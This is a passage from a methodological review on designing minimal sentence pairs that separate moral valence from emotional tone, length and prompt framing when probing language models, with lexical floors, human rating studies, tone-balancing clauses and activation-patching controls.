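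ETHICS was not designed to separate moral valence from emotional tone either. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the everyday-judgment task as a harder form of sentiment prediction, in which a model predicts how people would react to an event instead of recognising a reaction that the text already expresses. For the benchmark's utilitarianism task, workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. Two such scenarios are learning about a cancer on one's birthday and learning about it on one's wedding day, and nobody does anything wrong in either. A researcher who takes moral pairs from ETHICS should leave this task out, though its roughly 23,000 pairs could provide a control for tone.

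### Keeping the verb and changing its context

Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs by hand in which both halves share the action verb and differ in one or two other words. The set is called compositional because the moral verdict is supposed to come from combining those words with the rest of the sentence. For example, lying to humiliate a brother is worse than lying to protect him because of the motive. The set has four types of pairs, with 50 of each. The lexical floors in the table are explained below.

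| What changes | Moral half | Replacement in the immoral half | Lexical floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" | "humiliate" | 0.64 |
| Target | "He gave the last loaf of bread to the hungry stranger at the door" | "wealthy" | 0.59 |
| Consequence | "He kept the secret about the surprise to keep his sister safe today" | "hurt" | 0.61 |
| Role | "The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent prisoner from prison" | "guilty" | 0.57 |

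Every pair had to pass five gates, which a script checks automatically:

- The two halves differ in length by at most two words.
- Each half has between 8 and 20 words.
- The halves share at least 60% of their content words, which are the words left after removing "the", "to" and the like. The script divides the number of shared content words by the number in whichever half has more.
- Neither half contains any of 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder", "stole" and "assault".
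- No sentence appears twice in the set.

Each half of the motive pair in the table has six content words, and the two halves share five of them, so their overlap is 0.83. All 200 pairs passed after about five rounds of rewriting.

None of the gates measures tone or involves asking people which half of a pair is worse. Some of the verdicts are open to doubt. The judge who frees an innocent prisoner has still accepted a gift for doing it, and giving bread to a wealthy stranger is odd rather than wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues required four of five raters to agree, which would probably have caught a few such cases.

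### What a lexical floor measures

A word-count classifier gives each word k a weight w_k and adds up the weights of the words in a text. (Reblitz-Richardson's version also scales the counts so that rarer words matter more.) In a minimal pair the shared words add the same amount to both halves, so the scores differ only by the weights of the swapped words:

score(moral half) − score(immoral half) = w_protect − w_humiliate

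Two precautions keep the floor from being misleadingly low. The first is to put both halves of a pair in the training set or both in the test set. If the half with "protect" were in the training set and the half with "humiliate" in the test set, the classifier would be trained to associate "parents" and "brother" with the label "moral", and would tend to give that label to the test sentence, which is immoral. Errors like this can push accuracy below 50% and make a set look free of lexical cues when it isn't. The second precaution is to subtract any accuracy below 50% from 100%, so that 40% becomes 60%, because reliably wrong predictions also depend on a cue.

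The floor measured this way is 0.63 for the compositional pairs and 0.86 for the 240 pairs with loaded words, such as "betrayed" and "greeted". Changing the design clearly removed a lot of lexical signal. But the two sets aren't fully comparable, because only the compositional pairs contrast moral with immoral text.

The formula also shows what a low floor can and cannot establish. If neither swapped word occurs in any training pair, the classifier has no weight for either, gives both halves nearly the same score, and gets one of the two right. If a swapped word does occur in training, always on the same side, the classifier will usually get both halves right. So if a fraction q of the test pairs contain such a word, the floor is roughly

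q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

A floor of 0.86 then corresponds to q = 0.72, and a floor of 0.63 to q = 0.26. This rough model suggests that the floor depends mainly on how often an author reuses the same words. If 200 pairs each used a different violent verb and a different neutral one, their floor would be close to 0.5, although anyone could label every sentence from its verb. A low floor therefore doesn't show that the swapped words are mild, so a set also needs something like the list of 47 banned words.

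### Does the probe read morality or tone?

A probe on the finished OLMo-2 1B model reaches an accuracy of 0.858 on the compositional pairs, well above the floor of 0.63. For a stricter test, Reblitz-Richardson trained it on three of the four types and tested it on the type left out, which shares almost no swapped words with the others. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 0.848, and ranged from 0.80 to 0.91 across the four types. The word-count classifier reached only 0.598 on the same test.

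Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model reads moral valence from context, because a probe that merely recognised the swapped words could not have transferred to new ones. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a probe could also respond to the words' tone. "Protect", "welcome" and "safe" are pleasant, while "humiliate", "unwelcome" and "hurt" are unpleasant. The word-count classifier starts with no information about any of these words, so having seen "humiliate" in training doesn't help it with "hurt". OLMo-2 1B had already trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens of text, and its activations probably reflect the unpleasantness of both words. A probe that had learned to separate pleasant from unpleasant words could transfer to a new type of pair without representing anything about right and wrong. Part of the 25-point gap between 0.848 and 0.598 therefore comes from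 information about word meanings that the model has and the classifier lacks. A baseline that averages word vectors, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues used, would be a fairer comparison.

Reblitz-Richardson did not run a sentiment baseline on the compositional pairs. The study includes 210 sentiment pairs, which swap adjectives like "excellent" and "terrible", but uses them as a separate dataset to compare when different properties become readable during training. No probe trained on them was tested on the compositional pairs. For each dataset, the table gives the floor, the first training step at which mean probe accuracy across layers reached 0.70, and the accuracy at the last step studied.

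| Pairs | Lexical floor | Step at which accuracy reaches 0.70 | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded words against neutral ones | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.960 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.976 |
| Compositional | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.769 |
| Grammatical against ungrammatical | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.774 |

Sentiment becomes readable at step 2,000 and the compositional pairs only at step 5,000, but this gap is weak evidence against the tone explanation because the datasets become readable in exactly the order of their lexical floors. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that timing alone can't separate compositional encoding from lexical difficulty. In the transfer test, transfer to an unseen type first beat the word-count classifier at step 2,000, with an accuracy of 0.667, just when the sentiment pairs became readable. We would expect this if the probe relied on tone, though many other things about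 a model also improve in the first few thousand steps.

The missing sentiment baseline would be easy to run, because the sentiment pairs, the compositional pairs and the model are all available. One would train a probe on "excellent" and "terrible" and test it on "protect" and "humiliate". An accuracy near 0.85 would mean that tone is enough to explain the result. An accuracy near 0.5 would be strong evidence against that explanation, provided that the sentiment probe still worked on unpleasant text about subjects other than food and similar topics.

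In six of the eight compositional pairs that Reblitz-Richardson prints as samples, the moral half has the more pleasant word. These six include both role pairs ("innocent" against "guilty", and "protect" against "expose"). Reblitz-Richardson treats role pairs as the decisive case, because the floor is lowest there and the probe still reaches 0.85. But words like these leave the role pairs no better controlled for tone than the motive pairs.

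The two exceptions are both target pairs. "Hungry" is a less pleasant word than "wealthy", and a shivering child in the rain is no more pleasant to think about than a bored heir. If the other 48 target pairs are similar, a probe that had learned "pleasant word means moral" from the other three types should do badly on them, perhaps scoring below 50%. Yet accuracy was at least 80% for every type left out of training. This is the best evidence in the study that the probe picks up something beyond the tone of single words. It assumes that Reblitz-Richardson did not flip accuracies below 50% when scoring transfer (counting 10% as 90%, for example), because a probe that got nearly every target pair backwards would then look excellent.

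The target pairs are also the only ones with a clearly different construction. The printed motive, consequence and role pairs all put the difference in a statement of purpose: to protect a brother, to keep a sister safe, to free a prisoner. "Protect" appears in both a motive pair and a role pair. A probe trained on two of these types has to generalise fairly little to classify the third, so the average of 0.848 probably overstates how well it generalises, and the result for target pairs deserves more weight than the results for the other three types.

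Even a good result on target pairs does not rule out a broader version of the tone explanation, in which the model represents the tone of the whole sentence. For example, "hungry" is unpleasant, but giving one's last loaf to a hungry stranger is heart-warming. Representing that tone requires combining several words, so a model that does this would pass every test of compositionality in the study, even though the representation is not specific to morality. Results from other models make this a serious possibility. Liga and colleagues identified attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) that influence a model's moral answers. When the prompt did not contain the word "morally", these heads accounted for the same share of the effect on pairs where something good or bad merely happens to a person as on pairs about conduct that is good or bad by non-moral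 standards, such as prudence and manners.

An author can eliminate differences in the tone of single words by using exactly the same words in both halves of a pair. "He lied to the killer to save his friend" and "He lied to his friend to save the killer" contain each word the same number of times. Any method that only counts words, averages word vectors or adds up the pleasantness of individual words must therefore give both sentences the same score. Such methods get exactly half of these sentences right, so the floor is 0.5 whatever words the author chooses, and a probe that does better must be using word order. But most readers will still find the first sentence more pleasant, because it describes the rescue of a friend rather than a killer.

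## Can emotional tone be matched between right and wrong acts?

Psychologists have asked large groups of people to rate the same material for moral valence and emotional tone, to measure how closely the two are related. Their results suggest that an author can match the emotional tone of some pairs, but only by leaving out much of what people ordinarily call right and wrong.

### How closely morality and pleasantness go together

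For *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) asked 476 people to search the web for photographs of concepts such as theft, loyalty and cruelty. They added some pictures of their own, screened the pool and kept 2,941. They then had 2,716 people rate the pictures on five-point scales, including one from unpleasant to pleasant and one from immoral to moral, with about 35 ratings per picture on each scale. Hopp, Jargow and colleagues (2024) report in *The Dutch moral foundations stimulus database* that the pictures' average morality and average pleasantness have a correlation of 0.87. They selected 120 of the pictures for use in the Netherlands and ignored the pleasantness ratings because of this correlation.

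The correlation is even higher for text. Shirai and Watanabe (2024), in *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, used 389 short written episodes in which a person does something right, does something wrong, or has an experience unrelated to morality. They recruited 1,555 people through Yahoo's crowdsourcing service in Japan, and each person rated 26 episodes on nine-point scales. The episodes' average ratings for morality and pleasantness had a correlation of 0.96.

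Both correlations may be somewhat inflated because the same people gave both ratings, and someone who disliked an episode may have let that influence both answers. Both collections also contain many extreme acts, which tend to raise a correlation. But the ranges in the table below, which covers eight of Shirai and Watanabe's thirteen types of episode, show that the problem is real.

| Type of episode | Average pleasantness | Lowest and highest | Average morality |
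|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for someone | 7.41 | 6.18 to 8.03 | 7.63 |
| Fairness | 6.98 | 5.02 to 7.61 | 7.26 |
| Loyalty to one's group | 6.65 | 4.66 to 8.02 | 6.67 |
| Harming someone | 1.89 | 1.19 to 2.63 | 2.05 |
| Unfairness | 2.47 | 1.40 to 4.65 | 2.61 |
| Betrayal | 2.94 | 1.73 to 5.17 | 3.26 |
| Pleasant event without moral content | 6.88 | 5.89 to 7.67 | 5.83 |
| Unpleasant event without moral content | 3.43 | 2.64 to 4.13 | 4.99 |

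Right and wrong acts overlap in pleasantness only between 4.66 and 5.17. Every wrong act in that range is a betrayal, and the right acts in it show loyalty, fairness or respect for authority. These episodes could provide a few pairs about loyalty with equal tone, but none about harming or caring for someone, which are the most obvious examples of wrong and right. Even the betrayals are doubtful examples of wrong acts, because raters gave at least one of them a morality rating of 5.22, just on the moral side of the midpoint, and that one may well be in the range.

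Wrong acts are easier to match with merely unpleasant events, because many acts of unfairness and betrayal fall in the same range of pleasantness. Harm is again the exception, as the most pleasant act of harm (2.63) scored just below the least pleasant event (2.64). The events also aren't perfectly neutral morally. Raters judged people in pleasant events to be more moral than people in unpleasant ones (5.83 against 4.99), although Shirai and Watanabe wrote both kinds of event to be independent of any dealings with others. Either the pleasant events portray their characters as slightly good, or the tone of an event affects raters' moral judgments.

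Arousal, the strength of an emotion, is a smaller problem in text. In the written episodes it correlated only weakly with morality (−0.16) and did not differ significantly between right and wrong acts. Arousal is harder to match in photographs. When Hopp and colleagues sorted the image database, 79% of the moral pictures fell on the calm side of the scale and 61% of the immoral ones on the exciting side.

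### Unpleasant controls in brain imaging

Brain researchers faced the same confound when they compared moral sentences with unemotional ones. Moll, de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues (2002), in *Functional Networks in Emotional Moral and Nonmoral Social Judgments*, therefore added sentences that were unpleasant but had no moral content. Seven adults were scanned while reading 24 sentences of each of four kinds: moral ("He shot the victim to death"), unpleasant ("He licked the dirty toilet"), neutral ("He never uses the seat belt") and scrambled words. They silently judged each sentence right or wrong, in whichever sense of those words seemed to fit.

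A separate group of seven people took about as long to judge the moral sentences as the unpleasant ones, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the results. But the emotional tone differed, with average ratings of −2.02 for moral sentences, −0.88 for unpleasant ones and −0.05 for neutral ones. Participants commenting on the moral sentences mostly used words such as "pity" and "indignation", while the unpleasant sentences drew words such as "disgust". Across sentences, moral content and emotional impact had a correlation of 0.44.

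The moral sentences produced more activity than the unpleasant ones in the left medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, and in part of the left temporal lobe. The unpleasant sentences produced more in the left amygdala, which responds to emotionally striking things. Greater unpleasantness cannot explain the amygdala result, because the moral sentences were the more unpleasant ones. But it could explain the greater activity for moral sentences in the other two regions, so the imperfect match weakens the finding that the control was meant to protect. The study also had only seven participants, and its statistical method (a fixed-effects analysis) supports conclusions about them rather than about people in general. *The Neural Correlates of Moral Sensitivity* (Moll, De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues, 2002), a companion study with pictures, found that moral and other emotional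 scenes both activated the amygdala.

Later researchers improved on this design by rating a large pool of material before choosing from it. *Abnormal frontostriatal activity in recently abstinent cocaine users during implicit moral processing* describes a pilot study in which people rated 100 unpleasant pictures for how serious a moral violation they showed. The researchers put 25 of the highest-rated pictures in a moral set and 25 of the lowest-rated in a non-moral set, and matched the two sets for arousal and social complexity. *Neural correlates of moral and non-moral emotion in female psychopathy* gives the example of a drunk driver in the moral set, an angry driver in the non-moral set and a normal driver in a neutral set. These are close to minimal pairs, but matching on arousal doesn't ensure that the unpleasant pictures are equally unpleasant.

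### Changing the tone and keeping morality neutral

Cho and colleagues needed a similar control for language models. Their main finding is that when many models rate a sentence's grammar, or the price of an object in it, their ratings partly depend on the morality of the act described. A model could produce this pattern by reacting to unpleasantness rather than immorality.

The test used 17 scenes written without moral content, from the first warm day after a long winter to a dead rat behind the cupboard. Each scene had four versions, with either increasing numbers of grammatical errors or increasingly expensive objects in the background. If models react to pleasantness alone, their ratings of grammar and price should follow the scenes' pleasantness as closely as they follow morality in the original sentences.

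Among the 11 models whose grammar ratings followed morality, the correlation between those ratings and pleasantness averaged less than 0.2, compared with 0.37 for morality, and was statistically significant in only one model. Cho and colleagues conclude that moral content drives the effect and pleasantness doesn't, which is a little too strong. The correlation with pleasantness was positive in all 11 models, and with 68 sentences a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a weak effect of tone.

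Price ratings rose significantly with pleasantness in 8 of 19 models. In three of these, price correlated more strongly with pleasantness than with morality: Qwen2.5 7B (0.85 against 0.73), Qwen3 8B (0.82 against 0.67) and GPT-5.4 Nano (0.49 against 0.46). In other models, tone made hardly any difference. For OLMo-3.1 32B, the correlation was 0.06 with pleasantness and 0.89 with morality. Researchers therefore can't assume that if one model passes a tone control, another will too.

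Scenes in which nobody does anything right or wrong can show whether emotional tone alone produces an effect, but not how tone and morality interact.

### Adding a balancing clause

In their second control, Cho and colleagues kept the moral difference but tried to even out the tone. They added a clause with unpleasant content to the moral scenarios and one with pleasant content to the immoral scenarios. They again used 17 scenarios, with four versions of each.

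One pair is about a market stall. In the moral half, a competitor undercuts the narrator all morning and hardly anything sells. An old man then pays twenty too much, and the narrator runs after him to give it back. In the immoral half, a tour bus brings so many customers that the stall sells out by noon, and the narrator keeps the old man's extra twenty. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the moral half 7.0 for morality and the immoral half 2.8, and rated both 5.0 for pleasantness.

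Another pair takes place on a hospital ward, where the manager blames a night nurse for a wrong dose. In the moral half, the narrator's shift has run four hours over, and the narrator says that they gave the dose. In the immoral half, the ward has been quiet, and the narrator leaves on time and says nothing. Both halves have a pleasantness of 4.9. Their moral meaning is less clear, because the text never establishes who gave the dose, so the narrator in the moral half could be confessing or lying to protect a colleague.

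Across the whole sets, the clauses lowered the correlation between morality and pleasantness from 1.00 to 0.57 in the sentences about grammar and to 0.67 in those about price. This is an improvement, but all these figures come from ratings by Claude Opus 4.8, and no people rated the balanced sets. The model's ratings of morality, grammar and price agreed closely with human ratings or real prices on the original sentences, but nobody did the same check for pleasantness, the property the clauses were supposed to change. The correlation of 1.00 is also higher than either human figure, which might mean that the model doesn't fully distinguish morality from pleasantness.

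Tone is also easier to match when the wrong is minor. Keeping an old man's change is a petty wrong, so mentioning a good day's trade is enough to offset its negative tone. The original sentences include selling fake cancer medicine to desperate patients, and it's hard to think of a pleasant clause that would make that sound as positive as donating a kidney.

### What remained after adjustment

Cho and colleagues then checked whether one model, Qwen2.5 7B, still let morality influence its other ratings. They also partialled out pleasantness, which means removing from both sets of ratings whatever pleasantness predicts and correlating what is left. If m is morality, g the rating of grammar or price, and v pleasantness, the partial correlation is

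(r_mg − r_mv·r_gv) / √((1 − r_mv²)(1 − r_gv²))

The formula gives no answer for the original sentences, where r_mv is 1 and both the top and the bottom are zero.

| Balanced set | Morality and pleasantness | Morality and the other rating | After partialling out pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Price | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

All four correlations in the last two columns are statistically significant, and Cho and colleagues infer that the effect reflects moral value specifically. The evidence is reasonable for grammar. However, each set's 68 sentences are built from only 17 scenarios, so they provide less independent evidence than 68 unrelated sentences would. If the significance tests treated every sentence as independent, the results are less certain than they appear.

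The price result conflicts with the earlier control. In the morally neutral scenes, Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with pleasantness. In the balanced set, that correlation must have been only about 0.17 for partialling to leave the moral correlation at 0.46, assuming the value of 0.67 applies to the ratings used in the adjustment. Balancing may have reduced the correlation by pushing every scenario towards a middling tone. The scenes with a dead rat and a warm bath span nearly the whole scale, whereas both halves of the two printed pairs sit at about 5. When pleasantness varies so little, even a strong effect on price ratings would be hard to detect. The adjustment is therefore weak evidence that tone doesn't influence this model's price ratings in ordinary text, where tone varies much more.

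### Does the clause change the moral judgment?

The balancing clauses in the stall pair probably change the morality of the acts, not just the tone as intended. Returning twenty after a morning without customers is a bigger sacrifice than returning it on a good day, and many readers would admire it more. Keeping the money after selling out is also harder to excuse than keeping it when trade is bad. So for a human reader, the clauses may widen the moral difference while narrowing the difference in tone.

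In language models the effect may go the other way. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional passages before moral questions to see whether the answers changed, in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They selected 30 texts and 30 images from collections that people had rated for pleasantness, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant items. The texts describe mild events such as a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues removed anything extreme, such as a death in the family, because it could excuse someone from their usual duties. In some tests they wrote "later" between the passage and the question to make the passage seem less relevant.

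In one test, four models chose between two actions in 687 scenarios with a clearly better option, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. Putting an unpleasant passage before the scenario lowered Llama 3.2 3B's average probability of choosing the better action by 30 percentage points compared with no passage. Most of this drop came from adding text of any kind rather than from its tone, since no model's probability was more than about 9 points lower with an unpleasant passage than with a neutral one. Including a clause in both halves of a pair partly controls for the effect of extra text.

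Tone mattered much more when the models judged other people's conduct in 500 everyday situations. Unpleasant passages raised Gemma 3 4B's probability of answering "wrong" by 48 points compared with no passage, and by 53 compared with a neutral one. Pleasant passages tended to make models more approving, but the effect was weaker. On 250 longer stories from a Reddit forum, the answers still changed, but not in a consistent direction. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help.

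The results may not carry over to the strongest current models, because three of the four models tested were small and the fourth, GPT-4.1, showed weaker effects. Still, if a model behaves like Gemma 3 4B, a clause about a bad morning, added to balance the tone, lowers its evaluation of the person who returns the money, and one about a good morning may raise its evaluation of the person who keeps it. Balancing the tone would then also shrink the moral difference in the model's activations.

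Shaw and colleagues also concede that they cannot establish moral irrelevance for every purpose. For example, when Qwen3 4B was allowed to reason before answering, its reasoning included the possibility that an earlier experience with a messy roommate had put the user in a bad mood. The passage was meant as a distraction, but the model used it as relevant information about the user's state of mind.

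An author can test a clause about a character's good or bad morning by writing four versions, in which the character returns or keeps the money after each kind of morning. If the clause has no moral bearing, the verdicts on returning and keeping the money should differ by the same amount after both mornings. Both people and the model should judge the versions, because the clause may affect their verdicts in opposite ways.

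### A second difference between the texts

Even a morally inert clause creates a new confound, because the balanced sets pair hardship with good conduct and luck with bad conduct. Text about misfortune could therefore score as more moral along a direction computed from these pairs. This doesn't undermine Cho and colleagues' result, since they used the balanced sets only to test ratings, but it matters to anyone who wants to subtract one half from the other.

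Alternating the clauses doesn't solve this. Suppose the good act has a tone of +a and the bad act −a, while a pleasant clause adds c and an unpleasant one subtracts c. If a share p of the pairs has the unpleasant clause on the moral side and the pleasant one on the immoral side, and the rest have them the other way round, the average difference in tone is

2a − 2c(2p − 1)

The difference in tone is zero when p = 1 and c = a, but hardship then always predicts the moral label. When p = 1/2, hardship doesn't predict the label, but the difference in tone is 2a. No choice of p removes both the difference in tone and the link between hardship and the label unless a = 0, which means the acts already match in tone.

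The calculation also treats tone as a single quantity, but a model may represent the unpleasantness of bad luck separately from that of bad conduct. Two texts could then have the same overall rating but differ in both kinds of unpleasantness. A simple test is to score the morally neutral scenes. If the dead rat scores as moral and the warm bath as immoral, the direction partly reflects the balancing clauses.

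Adding a clause to each side also makes the pair less minimal. The two halves of the stall pair share only about 40% of their content words, below the 60% minimum that Reblitz-Richardson applied to the compositional pairs. Varying the hardships (illness in one pair, noise in another, bad weather in a third) would stop any one topic from predicting the label, though the difference between good and bad luck would remain.

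### Pleasant wrongs and painful duties

Instead of adding clauses, an author can choose acts whose own tone runs against their morality. A man might charm a widow out of her savings over a summer of dancing lessons, while a doctor tells two parents that their son will not wake up. Adding ordinary cases, such as a cruel insult and a welcome gift, gives four groups of texts:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
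|---|---|---|
| Right | Welcome gift | Doctor's bad news |
| Wrong | Charming swindle | Cruel insult |

If each group has the same number of texts and tone is equal within each column, subtracting the bottom row's average from the top row's gives a moral direction in which tone cancels. This doesn't require adding anything irrelevant to the texts. Subtracting the right column's average from the left's gives a tone direction from the same texts, and the researcher can check how far the two directions overlap.

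Immoral but pleasant acts are scarce in existing collections. If morality and pleasantness in the image database followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.87, only about five of its 2,941 pictures would be at least one standard deviation more immoral than average and also more pleasant than average. Crone and colleagues planned to add more pictures that are emotional but morally neutral. These would help researchers compare the two properties but would not add examples of pleasant immoral acts.

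Writers can produce more wrong acts with a pleasant tone, but judging by the episodes already written, most would probably be betrayals or swindles rather than acts of harm. A direction derived from them might represent dishonesty better than cruelty. The four groups also contain entirely different acts, so topic, setting and length all vary, which makes the groups better suited to testing a direction than to deriving one.

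### The same act in a different context

A pair stays minimal if both texts describe the same act and only its justification changes. Crone and colleagues point out that many people judge self-defence differently from an unprovoked assault even when the suffering is similar. In a pair built on this contrast, both texts contain the same blow, so its unpleasantness is the same in each.

The context can even reverse the usual tone, so that the moral sentence has the grimmer words, as in the pair about the hungry stranger and the loaf. Another example is "He smashed a stranger's car window to reach the choking baby" and the same sentence ending in "the birthday cake". Unlike the bad morning at the market, the choking baby is also the reason for the moral verdict. A single edit therefore changes both the tone and the verdict, and the sentences have no other difference to account for.

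Even with a context flip, the sentence about the baby is probably still more pleasant overall. The emergency is also a confound if every moral half contains one, so some pairs should put the emergency in the immoral half, as when a man breaks the window to steal the medicine that the baby needs. Context flips work well for separating justified from unjustified harm, but less well for everyday kindness, which seldom needs justifying.

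### Statistical adjustment

Adjusting for pleasantness requires no new texts, but how well it works depends on how much morality and pleasantness vary independently in the existing ones. If their correlation is r, only a share 1 − r² of the variation in morality is independent of pleasantness. A researcher then needs about 1/(1 − r²) times as many texts to estimate the moral effect as precisely as if the two were unrelated.

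| Material | Correlation | Independent share | Texts needed, relative to r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sentences about grammar | 0.57 | 68% | 1.5 times |
| Balanced sentences about price | 0.67 | 55% | 1.8 times |
| Photographs | 0.87 | 24% | 4.1 times |
| Written episodes | 0.96 | 8% | 13 times |
| Original sentences in *Value Entanglement* | 1.00 | 0% | No number is enough |

Adding more texts doesn't fix errors in the pleasantness ratings. Suppose a model's answers depend only on pleasantness, with a correlation of 0.5, and 30% of the variation in the pleasantness ratings is noise. After adjusting for these ratings, the partial correlation between morality and the answers would be 0.27 in material like the written episodes and 0.11 in material like the balanced grammar sentences, even though morality has no effect. This is a reason to treat the remaining 0.30 for grammar with some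 caution, and a good argument for balancing first and adjusting afterwards.

For a direction, the equivalent adjustment is to subtract the part that lies along a separately measured tone direction. This works well when the model's moral and tone directions are perpendicular. If their cosine is 0.7, however, the subtraction removes about half of the moral direction's squared length. Some of what is removed may be moral rather than tonal, particularly if feeling is part of how people judge right and wrong.

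Context flips seem the best starting point for deriving a direction, because they remove much of the difference in tone without adding an irrelevant clause. Charming swindles and painful duties can then be used to test the direction, and adjustment can deal with any remaining difference in tone. All of this depends on pleasantness ratings from people, which the balanced sets still lack. Collecting them need not take an enormous effort. About 35 ratings per picture were enough for Crone and colleagues to estimate the average to within half a point for most pictures on most of their five-point scales.

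## How are register, length and framing held fixed?

A model's activations reflect a text's length, sentence structure, narrator and formality, so the two halves of a moral pair have to match on these as well as on pleasantness. Liga and colleagues wrote two collections of pairs, and set the rules for the newer one in response to problems with the older one. A typical pair from the newer collection is "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground".

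### Counting tokens instead of words

Authors usually match length by counting words, but models process text as tokens. In the Llama and Qwen models that Liga and colleagues studied, "morally" is one token and "ethically" is two. Both halves of each new pair must have the same number of tokens in all 14 models. These models use three different tokenizers, so a script checked every pair with each one.

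The researchers needed this precision because they used activation patching. They ran a model on the worse half of a pair, replaced the output of one attention head with that head's output on the better half, and measured how much the model's answer changed. The replacement works position by position, so the fifth token of one half has to correspond to the fifth token of the other. In 26 or 27 of the 73 original moral pairs, depending on the model, the halves had different lengths, so the tokens after the edit no longer lined up. When the worse half was longer, the procedure never reached its last token, where the researchers read the model's answer.

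A difference in length between the two halves of a pair produced a false finding. An analysis of how signals reach the heads had seemed to reveal two kinds of pair, one with a "flat" profile across layers and one with a "layered" profile. Liga and colleagues then found that, in all 665 combinations of model and pair, the profile was layered exactly when the worse half had more tokens. The profiles therefore reflected which phrase was longer rather than how the models process morality.

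Unequal lengths also affect simpler methods. Suppose an author makes "She borrowed his bike" immoral by adding "without asking him first". If a researcher averages the activations of all tokens, each shared word counts for less in the immoral half. If the researcher takes only the last token, it is "bike" in one half and "first" in the other. One such pair does little harm, but if wrongdoing regularly takes more words to explain, length becomes a confound that adding pairs won't remove.

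An author can often keep the length fixed by swapping a word instead of adding one. For example, changing "with" to "without", or "before" to "after", can reverse the verdict.

### The size and place of the edit

The halves of each new pair differ in only one to three tokens. This rule also addresses a fault in the older material. Liga and colleagues had compared moral pairs with pairs about other norms, such as prudence and manners. The average edit was 4.2 tokens in the moral pairs and 7.7 in the others, and 81% of the added pairs about other norms began with different words in the two halves. Larger edits tend to change the activations more, so a difference between the two groups could have reflected the size of the edits.

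These models process text from left to right, so an edit early in a phrase can affect the activations on more tokens than an edit near the end. The new pairs therefore use four sentence templates, each of which changes a different part of the phrase: the opening verb, a small word such as "with" or "before", the object (or a word describing it), or a closing phrase that explains why someone acts. Each template accounts for 19% to 31% of the moral pairs and a similar share of the pairs about other norms. One pair about other norms, "Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip" and "Forgetting the tent before the first camping trip", has the same structure as the pair about the crying child, but the difference is a matter of prudence.

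A script made 5,000 random draws of 96 pairs from the spare pairs about other norms and kept the draw closest to the moral pairs in average length, edit size and edit position. Anyone who has written more pairs than they need can do the same, and it is much less work than adjusting pairs one at a time.

The template matching did not extend to the 40 descriptive pairs, which do not concern anyone's conduct. These are all noun phrases about a thing, such as "The taste of ripe strawberries". When Liga and colleagues added their 58 pairs about people's good or bad luck, they found that this difference in form explained at least half of what had looked like a special role for certain heads in judging conduct.

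### One frame and one set of answer words

Each phrase appears in three frames. The main frame begins with two fixed sentences, which call a sunny day at the beach good and a flat tire on the highway bad. The phrase follows, and the prompt ends with "is morally". The second frame ends with "is" instead, so comparing it with the main frame isolates the effect of the word "morally". The third frame keeps "is morally" but drops the two opening sentences, so comparing it with the main frame isolates their effect.

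The opening sentences are meant to make an evaluative word likely after "is", since almost anything could follow it otherwise. On the original pairs, Llama-3.2-1B assigned evaluative words 2% to 16% of the probability without these sentences and 31% to 63% with them.

The model's answer is a single score for every kind of pair:

S = P(positive words) − P(negative words)

One probability is a sum over 14 words such as "acceptable" and "justified", and the other is a sum over 14 words such as "wrong" and "bad". No phrase in the set contains any of these 28 words, because a model might simply repeat a word from the phrase.

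The original controls followed none of these rules. They were 32 pairs about things or situations, such as the weather in Paris in summer and in winter. They ended in phrases like "is typically", and each pair had its own answer words, such as "warm" and "cold". In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 attention heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs than on these controls. A naive reader would conclude that most of the model specialises in morality.

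Liga and colleagues then ran a pilot study in the same model with 81 pairs about other norms. These pairs used the same "is morally" frame and answer words as the moral pairs. The table compares a head's average effect on each kind of pair.

| Comparison | Same frame and answer words? | Ratio of average effects |
|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs to descriptive controls | No | 2.25 |
| Pairs about other norms to descriptive controls | No | 2.17 |
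| Moral pairs to pairs about other norms | Yes | 1.03 |

Patching a head has more than twice the effect on moral pairs that it has on the descriptive controls, but the same is true of pairs about manners and prudence, so moral content can't be the reason. The cause must be something that sets the controls apart from both other groups, which could be their frame, their answer words or the fact that they describe things. The pilot can't separate these three and covers only one small model, so it doesn't show that the frame alone doubles the effects.

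The average gap in score between the two halves was 0.25 for both the controls and the pairs about other norms, yet the effects of all heads on a pair added up to 1.6 for the controls and 3.4 for the other norms. This rules out a stronger preference between the halves as the explanation for the larger effects. Controls may therefore be poor even if they match the moral pairs in how clearly the model prefers one half.

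To remove any remaining difference of this kind, Liga and colleagues divided each head's effect on a pair by the total for all heads on that pair, so that a pair with large effects overall would not make every head look important. On the new pairs, the heads they had first identified as moral contributed about equally to moral verdicts and to verdicts based on other norms.

### Features that responded to "morally"

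The frame was a problem again when Liga and colleagues looked for moral features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks a model's activations into a weighted sum of many learned patterns, called features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. Liga and colleagues searched 14 sets of features from seven of their models for those that changed more between the halves of a moral pair than between the halves of a neutral one. They found between 37 and 222 per set.

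The researchers also found far fewer features that distinguished moral pairs from pairs about other norms in the same way. This may be because most of the features encode the judging of conduct in general, or because the moral pairs and the pairs about other norms both ended in "is morally", while the neutral pairs did not. To test whether the ending was the reason, they swapped the endings and measured the average activation of 91 such features in Llama-3.2-1B.

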